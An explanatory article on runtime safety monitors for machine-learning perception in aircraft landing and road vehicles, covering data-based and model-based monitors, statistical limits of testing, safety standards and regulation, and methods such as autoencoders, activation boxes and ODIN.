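# Can safety monitors for machine learning be trusted alone, and how can data-based monitors be combined with formal verification?

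## Machine-learning components and the monitors that watch them

A safety monitor runs beside one part of a machine and blocks that part's output when the output may be dangerous. Such monitors predate machine learning. On a mobile factory robot, a monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle and stop the robot in time. Neural networks now perform tasks, such as finding a pedestrian or a runway in a camera image, for which nobody can write such a simple rule. Engineers build monitors for these networks too, and most of those monitors are themselves learned, usually from the same data as the network. It is an open question whether a learned monitor is enough where an error can kill people, or whether it also needs a mathematical proof or some other independent check.

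### One image, from camera to fallback

A network that locates runways for camera-based aircraft landing is a good example of a machine-learning component whose output needs monitoring. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small object-detection network on synthetic images of runways seen from an approaching aircraft. For each image, the network returns a rectangle around the runway and a confidence score. In a full landing system, a later stage would compute the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the position estimate by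 hundreds of metres.

Dario and colleagues apply three checks to each camera image, two before the network runs and one after. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors supply, with a cone of permitted approaches. The cone covers distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, descent paths of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and deviations of up to 4 degrees to either side, with limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The second measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. After the network produces its rectangle, the third compares the numbers in the network's final layer with the ranges that correct detections produced during training. The rectangle goes on to the next stage only if all three checks pass;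 otherwise the system discards the image or the rectangle.

The fallback is what the aircraft does next. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) lists the usual choices: a less capable but safe system takes over, a human operator takes over, or the machine goes into a fail-safe mode. On an approach, the pilot might fly the landing by hand, or climb away and try again.

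The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for adding a monitor. Engineers cannot easily trace how a network arrived at an answer, and they cannot test it on every image it might receive. The other two reasons are more basic. The network lacks a full specification, because no engineer can write down which arrangements of pixel values contain a runway. Engineers instead supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers fit them, which leaves no document against which anyone could check the result line by line. Networks can also be overconfident, so the confidence score they already report is not enough. The score comes out of the same computation as the rectangle, and whatever spoils the rectangle can also spoil the score. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for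 Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) notes that networks can be wrong "even with 100% confidence".

During testing, an engineer can compare the network's rectangle with the true one. The true one isn't available when the aircraft is on approach, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error.

### Four outcomes, and what a rejection is worth

The network's output for an image is either correct or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The monitor fails when it accepts a wrong output (a miss) or rejects a correct one (a false alarm). Dario and colleagues measured these outcomes on 2,212 test images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. They used a strict standard, counting an output as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70 percent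 of the area the two cover together. With only the final-layer check switched on, the results were as follows (the share of correct and accepted images is obtained by subtraction).

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 73.2% (normal operation) | 6.6% (false alarm) |
| Network wrong | 16.2% (miss) | 4.0% (error caught) |

The network erred on about one image in five, the monitor caught about a fifth of those errors, and most of its alarms fell on images that the network had handled correctly. These figures come from one simple monitor on one small network, so they are little guide to how well the best learned monitors can perform. They do show why a single accuracy figure describes a monitor poorly. Misses reduce safety, false alarms reduce availability, and adjusting the threshold to reduce one generally increases the other.

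Dario and colleagues count each wrong output that the monitor rejects, shown in the bottom right cell, as a gain in safety. This assumes that the rest of the system does something safe after the rejection, which their experiment does not test and no monitor can guarantee. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues stress that this assumption often fails. Handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. Emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway, and an aircraft on approach cannot stop at all. Switching to a simpler controller would be the natural alternative, but for a system that relies on vision, it is hard to design one that does not itself need machine learning to know where it is.

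If the fallback carries some risk, false alarms are also harmful, because each one exposes people to that risk needlessly. A monitor that rejects almost everything only moves the danger from the network to the fallback, so it is not a cautious choice.

### Data-based and model-based monitors

Two of the three checks on the runway image use criteria that engineers computed from training images: the acceptable range of brightness and the acceptable values in the network's final layer. Monitors like these are called data-based because their decision rules are learned or calibrated from data, usually the component's own training data. The term comes from the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, who applied it to monitors of a network's inputs, inner values and outputs.

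The cone check is different because people who know how aircraft land wrote down its limits beforehand. Ferreira and colleagues call such monitors rule-based. The last sentence of their paper also mentions "model-based monitors" without defining them. A workable definition is a monitor that checks a stated property against an explicit model, though "model" can mean three different things here.

A monitor can check a network's output against a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for a network that locates the runway's corners and other reference points in an image. Using the recorded real positions of those points and the camera's known properties, the monitor works out the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the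 network's points, calculates where the real points would appear from there, and measures the mismatch. If the mismatch is large, no view of that runway could produce the network's points, so the monitor rejects the output. Four corners give eight image coordinates, but position and orientation account for six unknowns, so the check can miss errors that happen to mimic the same runway from another viewpoint. The monitor also still depends on learning, because it weights the mismatch by the network's own estimates of its uncertainty.

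"Model" can also mean a set of rules that state what is safe, such as the landing cone or the factory robot's braking rule. In practice, these rules depend on some physics (a braking distance assumes something about the brakes and the floor), but they state explicitly only what must hold.

Formal verification can also be applied to the network itself. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, a long but known sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, so its properties can be proved. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents an enlarged dataset of runway images, mentions work that applied formal verification to networks for finding runway keypoints and obtained guarantees of robustness, meaning that bounded changes to the input cannot significantly change the answer. Such a proof does not by itself show that the answer matches the real scene. If the network mistakes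 a taxiway for the runway, a proof of robustness around that image shows that it will keep making that mistake under small disturbances.

Some monitors fit both families, such as those that measure how far one can alter an input before the network changes its answer and raise an alarm when that distance is short. The check is model-based because the distance is a property of the network's function, but the 2021 benchmark lists the method as data-based because the alarm threshold comes from training data.

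### Permitted, familiar and correct

People often treat three properties of an image as one: whether it falls within the conditions engineers designed the system for, whether it resembles the training images, and whether the network gets it right. This causes a good deal of confusion about monitors.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues used a definition that follows *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). It requires a runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway in view, clear daylight and no bad weather. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely within its declared ODD.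 The developer sets the ODD's boundary, which can easily differ from what the data covers. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset lay inside the approach cone, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest before training.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those drawn from the distribution of the training data. This definition doesn't specify how different the input must be. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of everyday photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. The data don't determine at which step the images left the distribution, so whoever builds a test set has to choose.

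Model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular component is correct. ("Model" means the network here, as it usually does in machine learning.) Guérin and colleagues write it as

$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs, $f(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. The perfect monitor accepts every input in $D_f$ and rejects every other. Since the set depends on $f$, two networks with the same training data will probably have different scopes and need different monitors, whereas a perfect detector of OOD inputs would be the same for both. Nobody can compute $D_f$ in operation, because that would take the true answers. It serves as the standard for judging monitors afterwards, on labelled data. (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" for something narrower: an image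 in which the network's inner layers register too few runway features.)

An image can be outside the ODD and unlike the training data, yet still be one the network handles correctly. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, which is outside the ODD, to their test images. At the heaviest setting, the images looked unlike the clear training images, so the image-appearance check rejected almost all of them. The network had placed its rectangle correctly on 70.7 percent of the test set, and the check rejected about 94 percent of those correct cases (66.6 percent of the whole test set). These rejections are false alarms when judged by model scope, though one may still want to reject such images on the principle that one should not rely on success outside the design conditions.

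The opposite case, in which the monitors accept an image that the network gets wrong, is more worrying. This happened with 12.7 percent of the ordinary test images, without fog, which passed both the cone check and the appearance check. The appearance check is crude, so some of these images may have been unfamiliar in ways that brightness and edges do not capture. But even a perfect measure of familiarity would not catch every error. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, points out that a network usually misclassifies some of its own training examples. A flawless OOD detector would accept all of these examples, because no input is more familiar to the network.

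### The argument from the 2021 benchmark

Ferreira and colleagues, at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, tested three data-based monitors on image classifiers and concluded that such monitors do not give enough confidence for use in a safety-critical application. The next step was therefore to explore how to combine them with model-based monitors.

As an argument, with the unstated steps filled in, this runs:

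1. Safety-critical use demands a certain level of confidence that dangerous outputs will not get through.
2. Data-based monitors do not reach that level.
3. They fall short because of how engineers make them, from data, and mostly from the same data as the component.
4. So a safe system needs something made in another way, such as a model-based monitor.

The benchmark is directly relevant only to the second step. The first step needs a figure, or at least a standard, before anyone can say that a monitor falls short. The conclusion depends mostly on the third step, which has the least support in the paper. If the tested monitors did badly because the methods were new or the thresholds were poorly chosen, the solution is to improve the learned monitors, and the conclusion does not follow.

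The 2021 paper itself also brings out a difficulty with the last step. Engineers turned to data-based monitors because model-based monitors were mostly unavailable for camera images. There is usually no independent way to confirm what an image shows without machine learning, and no obvious way to state a safety property for a single classification. Anyone who proposes model-based monitors as a remedy therefore has to explain where they will come from. The runway is an easier case because it has a surveyed shape and a fixed place on the map, so the network's output can be checked against its geometry. A road sign is harder to check, since a laser scanner may confirm that a flat object stands at the roadside but cannot tell which speed limit is painted on it.

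## What counts as sufficient confidence in a safety-critical system

The 2021 benchmark gives no figure for the confidence that safety-critical use requires. Engineers who build protection systems for chemical plants and aircraft have used such figures for decades and state them in two ways.

### Failure on demand and failure per hour

The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. A relief valve with a pfd of 0.01 will stay shut in about one of every hundred pressure surges that should open it. This measure suits equipment that is needed only occasionally, while a failure rate per hour is better for equipment that has to work all the time, such as an aircraft's flight controls.

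IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses both measures. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of tolerable failure.

| Safety integrity level | Average pfd, for at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
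| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns are consistent. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten has roughly one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

Each error the component makes is a demand on the monitor, and errors usually come far more often than once a year. Suppose a network processes one image per second and errs on one image in 10,000. It errs about every 2.8 hours, or some 3,000 times in a year of continuous running, so the hourly column applies. A monitor that catches 99 percent of these errors misses one about every 278 hours, or 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 360 times the upper limit for level 1. This comparison overstates the risk, because many wrong outputs do no damage. For example, a later stage can ignore a runway rectangle that jumps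 away for a single frame. Still, a monitor's catch rate is not enough to judge it without knowing how often the component errs.

Civil aviation sets the acceptable probability of a failure according to its effects. Under AMC 25.1309, EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people is catastrophic and should have an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition and 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which cuts safety margins or adds to the crew's workload without putting the aircraft in immediate danger. Each figure covers a whole failure condition, and designers divide it among the parts that could contribute to the failure.

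These probabilities work well for hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but a mistake in a program is there from the first day and causes an error whenever an input triggers it. Aviation authorities therefore ask for development assurance for software instead of a failure probability. Development assurance is a discipline of written requirements, reviews and tests that becomes stricter from level D up to level A. Level C corresponds to major failure conditions, B to hazardous ones and A to catastrophic ones.

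Development assurance depends on tracing each piece of code to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing an aviation standard for machine learning, points out that a trained network breaks this traceability. Because assessors can learn less from reading the design, they have to rely more on how the component behaves in tests.

### How many caught errors a claim needs

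Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It will pass $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, an engineer needs a run of passes so long that a system which failed with probability $p$ would complete it at most 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

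The approximation holds for small $p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$.

A monitor's miss rate can be measured only on inputs where the component errs. To show a miss rate below 1 percent, the monitor must be tested on 299 errors and catch every one. If the component errs once in 10,000 images, collecting those errors takes about 3 million images, each drawn independently from the conditions of use and labelled with the true answer. If the monitor misses one error, the test requires about 470 errors, or 4.7 million images.

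A monitor that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the claimed rate, has a 22 percent chance of catching 299 errors in a row. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a monitor would need to miss only about one error in 5,800.

The test takes longer when the component is better, because errors are rarer. Dario and colleagues' runway network made nearly 450 errors on 2,212 test images, but an error rate of one in five is far too high for landing an aircraft. Independent trials are also hard to get. The images come from 79 runways, about 28 for each, and a network that misreads the markings of one runway may do so in many of that runway's images. Video images are even less independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers 3 million in 28 hours, but most of them show nearly the same scene as the image before. If each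 approach counts as one independent trial, and the network errs on one approach in 10,000, the test needs 3 million approaches.

Engineers can collect errors faster by causing them on purpose, for example by blurring images or adding fog. But a monitor's miss rate on these errors may differ from its miss rate on the errors that occur in use. Dario and colleagues' image-appearance check would have seemed excellent if tested only in heavy artificial fog, but it missed many errors on ordinary images.

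If the component errs on 1 image in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1 error in 100, one image in a million produces a wrong output that the monitor accepts. By the same formula, the 3 million images are enough to establish this combined rate directly, provided none of them produces such an output. Testing the monitor on its own therefore does not reduce the number of images needed if the errors have to come from ordinary operation. It helps only when engineers have some other source of evidence about the monitor, such as a proof or a stock of errors that they have good reason to think representative.

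### Failure rates too low to test

For the rarest failures, the formula requires an impractical amount of testing. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined the apparent ways around it. One is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults, then extend the curve to the target. Another is to run several separately written versions of a program and assume that they fail independently. Each method depends on an assumption (the shape of the curve or the independence of failures) that would have to be established to the same extreme precision, which takes just as much testing.

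In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person should believe after watching a system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. If the person begins with no preference among possible failure rates (formally, a flat prior over the rate $\lambda$), the probability that the system survives a further $t$ hours is

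$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justifies only even odds of surviving the next thousand, and very little confidence about the next million. Any greater confidence must come from before the test, for example from the simplicity of the design or experience with similar products. Such evidence can be good. Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing cannot show that a particular system has a very low failure rate, not that such systems cannot exist.

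A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate 3 billion hours in just over eight years. But someone has to determine the correct answer for every case in which the network might have erred, and on a strict reading each software update restarts the count. Simulators can accumulate the hours much faster, but the result is then only as good as the match between simulated and real images.

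### A monitor as one layer among several

An obvious objection is that no single monitor has to reach 10⁻⁹. Take a system whose component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. If the monitor misses one such error in 100, and the remaining safeguards fail to prevent harm in one of every 100 misses, accidents occur at a rate of

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour.}$$

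The monitor's own target is a miss rate of 1 percent, for which 299 caught errors suffice.

The objection is sound, and IEC 61508 rests on the same idea. Engineers estimate the risk without protection, decide what risk is tolerable, and require the protective functions to bring the risk down to that level. The objection also means that the first premise of the argument from the 2021 benchmark cannot use a single figure for every application. If a monitor only has to cut the rate of dangerous errors tenfold, an engineer can show that it does so with as few as 29 errors, provided the monitor catches them all. Some simple monitors cannot achieve even a tenfold cut. The final-layer check on the runway network, for example, caught only about a fifth of the errors.

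The other numbers in the product are then the difficult ones to establish. Each factor has to hold in cases where the earlier safeguards have already failed. The second factor is the monitor's miss rate on dangerous errors, which may be worse than its miss rate on errors in general. The third is the failure rate of a pilot or backup system that has received no warning, and a pilot who has learned to rely on the alarm may be slow to notice a problem when it doesn't sound. Engineers can multiply failure rates measured separately for each layer only if the layers fail independently. The component's own error rate also needs evidence, because the calculation is wrong if dangerous errors are ten times as common as expected.

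### What regulators and standards bodies ask of monitors

European aviation guidance treats a monitor as an addition to evidence about the network. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02), EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training and the testing of the model. A separate part of the framework, safety risk mitigation, addresses the risk that remains when nobody can open the "AI black box" far enough. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) lists the corresponding objectives from EASA's 2021 guidance. The developer must first judge whether the evidence from learning assurance and explainability is sufficient, and must add mitigation where it is not. A run-time monitor is one form of mitigation, and neither objective specifies a miss rate for it.

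For now, EASA will accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in equipment below assurance levels A and B. On board an aircraft, that means level C at most, the level for major failure conditions.

This limit matters for monitors because ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets designers lower the level of one part if an independent part guards against its errors. When a catastrophe would require both parts to go wrong, one may be at level C if the other is at level A, or both may be at level B. In principle, a conventional monitor at level A could therefore guard a network at level C. A learned monitor could not take that role, since EASA would accept it only up to level C as well.

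EASA limits this option further by ruling out any reduction in assurance level for items inside a machine-learning constituent, which includes the conventional processing before and after the network. Developers therefore cannot use a monitor in the same constituent to justify a lower level for the network. It is less clear whether a monitor outside the constituent would justify one.

ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in aircraft, goes furthest in relying on the monitor. As He and Schumann describe it, the network's output is treated as unassured, and a separately certified monitor, written as conventional software, watches the network in flight and switches to an assured fallback when the network cannot be trusted. A conventional monitor can still depend on data. He and Schumann's own monitor checks logical formulas about an aircraft taxiing along a runway, and some of the numbers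 in those formulas come from a statistical analysis of simulated runs, so certifying the code does not establish that the numbers are right.

The aviation rules were still unfinished in autumn 2026. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, the agency had not published its responses by September, and a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, was still to come. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present, where no pilot can take over from the monitor. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and suggests that regulators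 ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, is also a draft. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gave a target of 31 December 2026. The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change in use. Like EASA's guidance, it stops at level C for airborne equipment, but for air traffic management software it goes one level higher than EASA's current limit. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with safety expressed as performance at set thresholds and an accepted error rate. This approach again relies on testing, with the sample sizes that testing requires.

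Outside aviation, the main general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that offers guidance without binding requirements. It distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a non-AI safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. A learned monitor belongs to the first group because it is a safety function that contains AI. A conventional braking rule that overrides a network belongs to the second.

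Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will turn this guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 keeps the same division, and developers should use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply. Part 1 was still under development in May 2026. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives worked examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC records.

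ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. One clause covers applying ISO 26262, the established standard for safety-related electronics in cars, to the development of AI systems.

### What engineers say about specifying a monitor

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight came from five companies in fields such as carmaking, automated driving and telecommunications, and two were academics with industrial experience. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups.

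Five interviewees had trouble defining the metrics and limits for a run-time check, and several did not know how a network's confidence score related to correct behaviour. Four could see only the network's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details. ISO 26262 did not help much. One engineer explained that it sets an acceptable number of hardware faults per hour, but for software it prescribes a process and gives no failure rates.

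Interviewees also raised practical problems that reliability targets don't cover. Computers in cars have little spare capacity, so a monitor has to be small and fast. One developer of automated driving functions added that a second check on the network's detections also discards some correct ones.

One function developer complained that "safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", and thought the two should provide it together. Heyn and colleagues explain that, because existing standards do not suit machine learning, companies often make the safety case through a monitor that contains no machine learning and treat the network as not safety-critical. These companies then have to show that the network cannot disturb the monitor, for instance by corrupting its memory.

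This is one person's judgement from a small study, and it concerns conventional monitors, whereas the criticism in the 2021 benchmark concerned learned ones. But it does identify a weakness in the practice. If nobody sets safety requirements for the network, nobody limits how often it errs, and a network that errs ten times as often cancels the benefit of a monitor that misses a tenth of the share of errors. The companies do have some reason for the practice, because assessors know how to examine conventional software and have no comparable method for a network.

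Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor. This might also allow smaller and faster monitors that reject fewer correct outputs. Requirements on the model would lead to requirements on its training data, and the interviewees did not know how to write those either. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, how much rain and how much snow.

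## How data-based monitors decide

A data-based monitor usually learns what is normal from the same images used to train the network, so the mix of darkness, rain and snow in those images affects both. Most of these monitors compute a score, a single number for how far the present case departs from the training data, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues group the methods by whether they measure the network's input, the values inside it, or its output.

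### Inputs: rebuilding the image

A common input monitor uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts the autoencoder until it rebuilds the training images with little error. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the autoencoder has to exploit regularities that the images share, such as the round shape and red rim of a speed-limit sign. An image without those regularities tends to come back distorted. If $g(x)$ is the rebuilt version of image $x$, the score can be the sum of the squared differences over all pixels,

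$$e(x) = \sum_i \big(x_i - g(x)_i\big)^2,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $e(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The version in the 2021 benchmark learns to turn a noisy copy of an image into a clean image of a known class, and it needs a separate model for each class.

Because the score sums over pixels, it is sensitive to changes that affect the whole image, such as fog, but a small detail can matter more. If dirt turns the 3 on a speed-limit sign into an 8, only a few pixels change, and the autoencoder may still rebuild the sign well because it was also trained on signs with an 8.

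Reconstruction also gives an image the same score regardless of which network the monitor protects. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct an image well even when the protected network gets it wrong. They consider input monitors effective when the ODD is clearly defined and the network is reliably correct within it. When the network also makes mistakes on ordinary images, they prefer a monitor that uses information from the network itself.

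### Internal values: a box around past activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed a monitor that uses a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce. After training, the engineer runs the training images through the network again and, for each image it classifies correctly, records the activations of one layer near the output. For each class, the engineer notes the lowest and highest value of every neuron in that layer. These ranges define a box with one dimension per neuron. In operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer only if the new activations lie inside the box for the predicted class.

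Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three correctly classified images of stop signs give activations of (0.2, 1.0), (0.5, 1.4) and (0.4, 0.8). The first neuron ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second from 0.8 to 1.4, so the box is [0.2, 0.5] by [0.8, 1.4]. If a new image gives activations of (0.45, 1.9) and the network classifies it as a stop sign, the monitor raises an alarm because 1.9 is above 1.4. If another image gives activations of (0.3, 0.9) and the network wrongly classifies it as a stop sign, the monitor accepts the error because both values are in range.

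The engineer can make the monitor more lenient by enlarging the box about its centre, here (0.35, 1.1). An enlargement of 10 percent gives [0.185, 0.515] by [0.77, 1.43], with these effects on four new images that the network calls stop signs:

| Activations | Network's answer | Original box | Box enlarged by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 1.20) | correct | false alarm | accepted |
| (0.40, 1.42) | wrong | error caught | miss |
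| (0.45, 1.90) | wrong | error caught | error caught |
| (0.30, 0.90) | wrong | miss | miss |

Enlarging the box removes a false alarm but adds a miss. Correcting the error at (0.30, 0.90) would require shrinking the box to less than two thirds of its size, but even the slightest shrinkage excludes all three training images because they lie on the original border.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce such misses by sorting each class's activations into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. This removes empty regions, such as the corner near (0.2, 1.4), where no training image fell. Clustering does not help with the point (0.30, 0.90), which lies midway between two training images.

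The method assumes that activations near the output are similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. This is reasonable for correct answers but weaker for wrong ones. The remaining layers compute the answer from these activations alone, so any image that the network classifies as a stop sign must have activations in the region that leads to that answer. The box built from the training images covers part of this region, so the monitor catches an error only when the activations fall in the region but outside the box.

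The size of the box depends on the amount of data. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class from the German traffic-sign dataset, too few for the boxes' ranges to stabilize, so they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10 percent. Their boxes have one dimension for each neuron, but the 2021 benchmark describes the box as two-dimensional and tests several ways of reducing the activations to two numbers. Its results may therefore not fully apply to the original method.

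### Outputs: confidence and temperature

A classifier's last step usually turns its raw outputs into numbers that add up to one. For $N$ classes with raw outputs $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the softmax function gives class $i$ the value

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(f_j(x)/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. The simplest output monitor takes the largest of these values as the network's confidence and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. This is a box monitor on the output layer, with a range from the threshold to 1 for the chosen class and no limits on the others.

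Because the function is exponential, a modest lead of one raw output over the others produces a confidence close to 1, even on images that have nothing to do with the task. When Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave a classifier of handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of clothing, it assigned about 4,000 of them a confidence of 0.95 or more for some digit (*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, 2023).

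*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which raises the temperature $T$ after training. This never changes which class comes first, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose a network with the classes dog, cat and truck gives a familiar photograph of a dog the raw outputs 10, 8 and 0, and an unfamiliar image the outputs 8, 3 and 3. At $T=1$, the dog photograph has a confidence of 0.88 and the unfamiliar image 0.99, so no threshold could keep the photograph and reject the unfamiliar image. At $T=10$, the order reverses, with confidences of 0.457 for the photograph and 0.452 for the unfamiliar image.

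The reason is that, at $T=1$, the score depends mostly on the closest rival, and a dog resembles a cat. At high temperatures, a series expansion gives

$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \big[f_{\hat y}(x)-f_i(x)\big]},$$

where $\hat y$ is the winning class. The score now depends on the sum of the winner's leads over all its rivals, which is 12 for the dog and 10 for the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. On familiar images, the winner was further ahead of the other classes on average, even when one similar class came close.

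Before scoring an image, ODIN also shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the confidence. This tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

The resulting score is useful for ranking images, but it is not the probability that the network is right. Liang and colleagues often used $T=1000$, which puts every score just above $1/N$. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that engineers use a much lower temperature when they want calibrated confidence, which is a stated probability that matches how often the network is correct.

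### Distances, disagreement and change over time

A box treats each neuron separately, so it ignores combinations of values that never occur together. Suppose that two neurons both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The activations (1.5, −1.5) are unremarkable for each neuron alone but very odd as a pair. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

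$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu)},$$

where $v$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ their average in training and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. The distance is 6.7 for (1.5, −1.5) and only 1.5 for (1.5, 1.5). The formula suits activations that form a single elliptical cloud, and it can mislead when a class has several separate clusters.

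A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest training example, so it makes no assumption about shape. Liang and colleagues warn that such methods are unreliable on raw images, which have too many dimensions, so applying them to the activations of a late layer is more promising. Even there, the misclassified image at (0.30, 0.90) would pass, so the box's shape was not the reason it was missed. The image is 0.14 from two of the training images, whereas the training image at (0.5, 1.4) is 0.5 from the nearest other training image.

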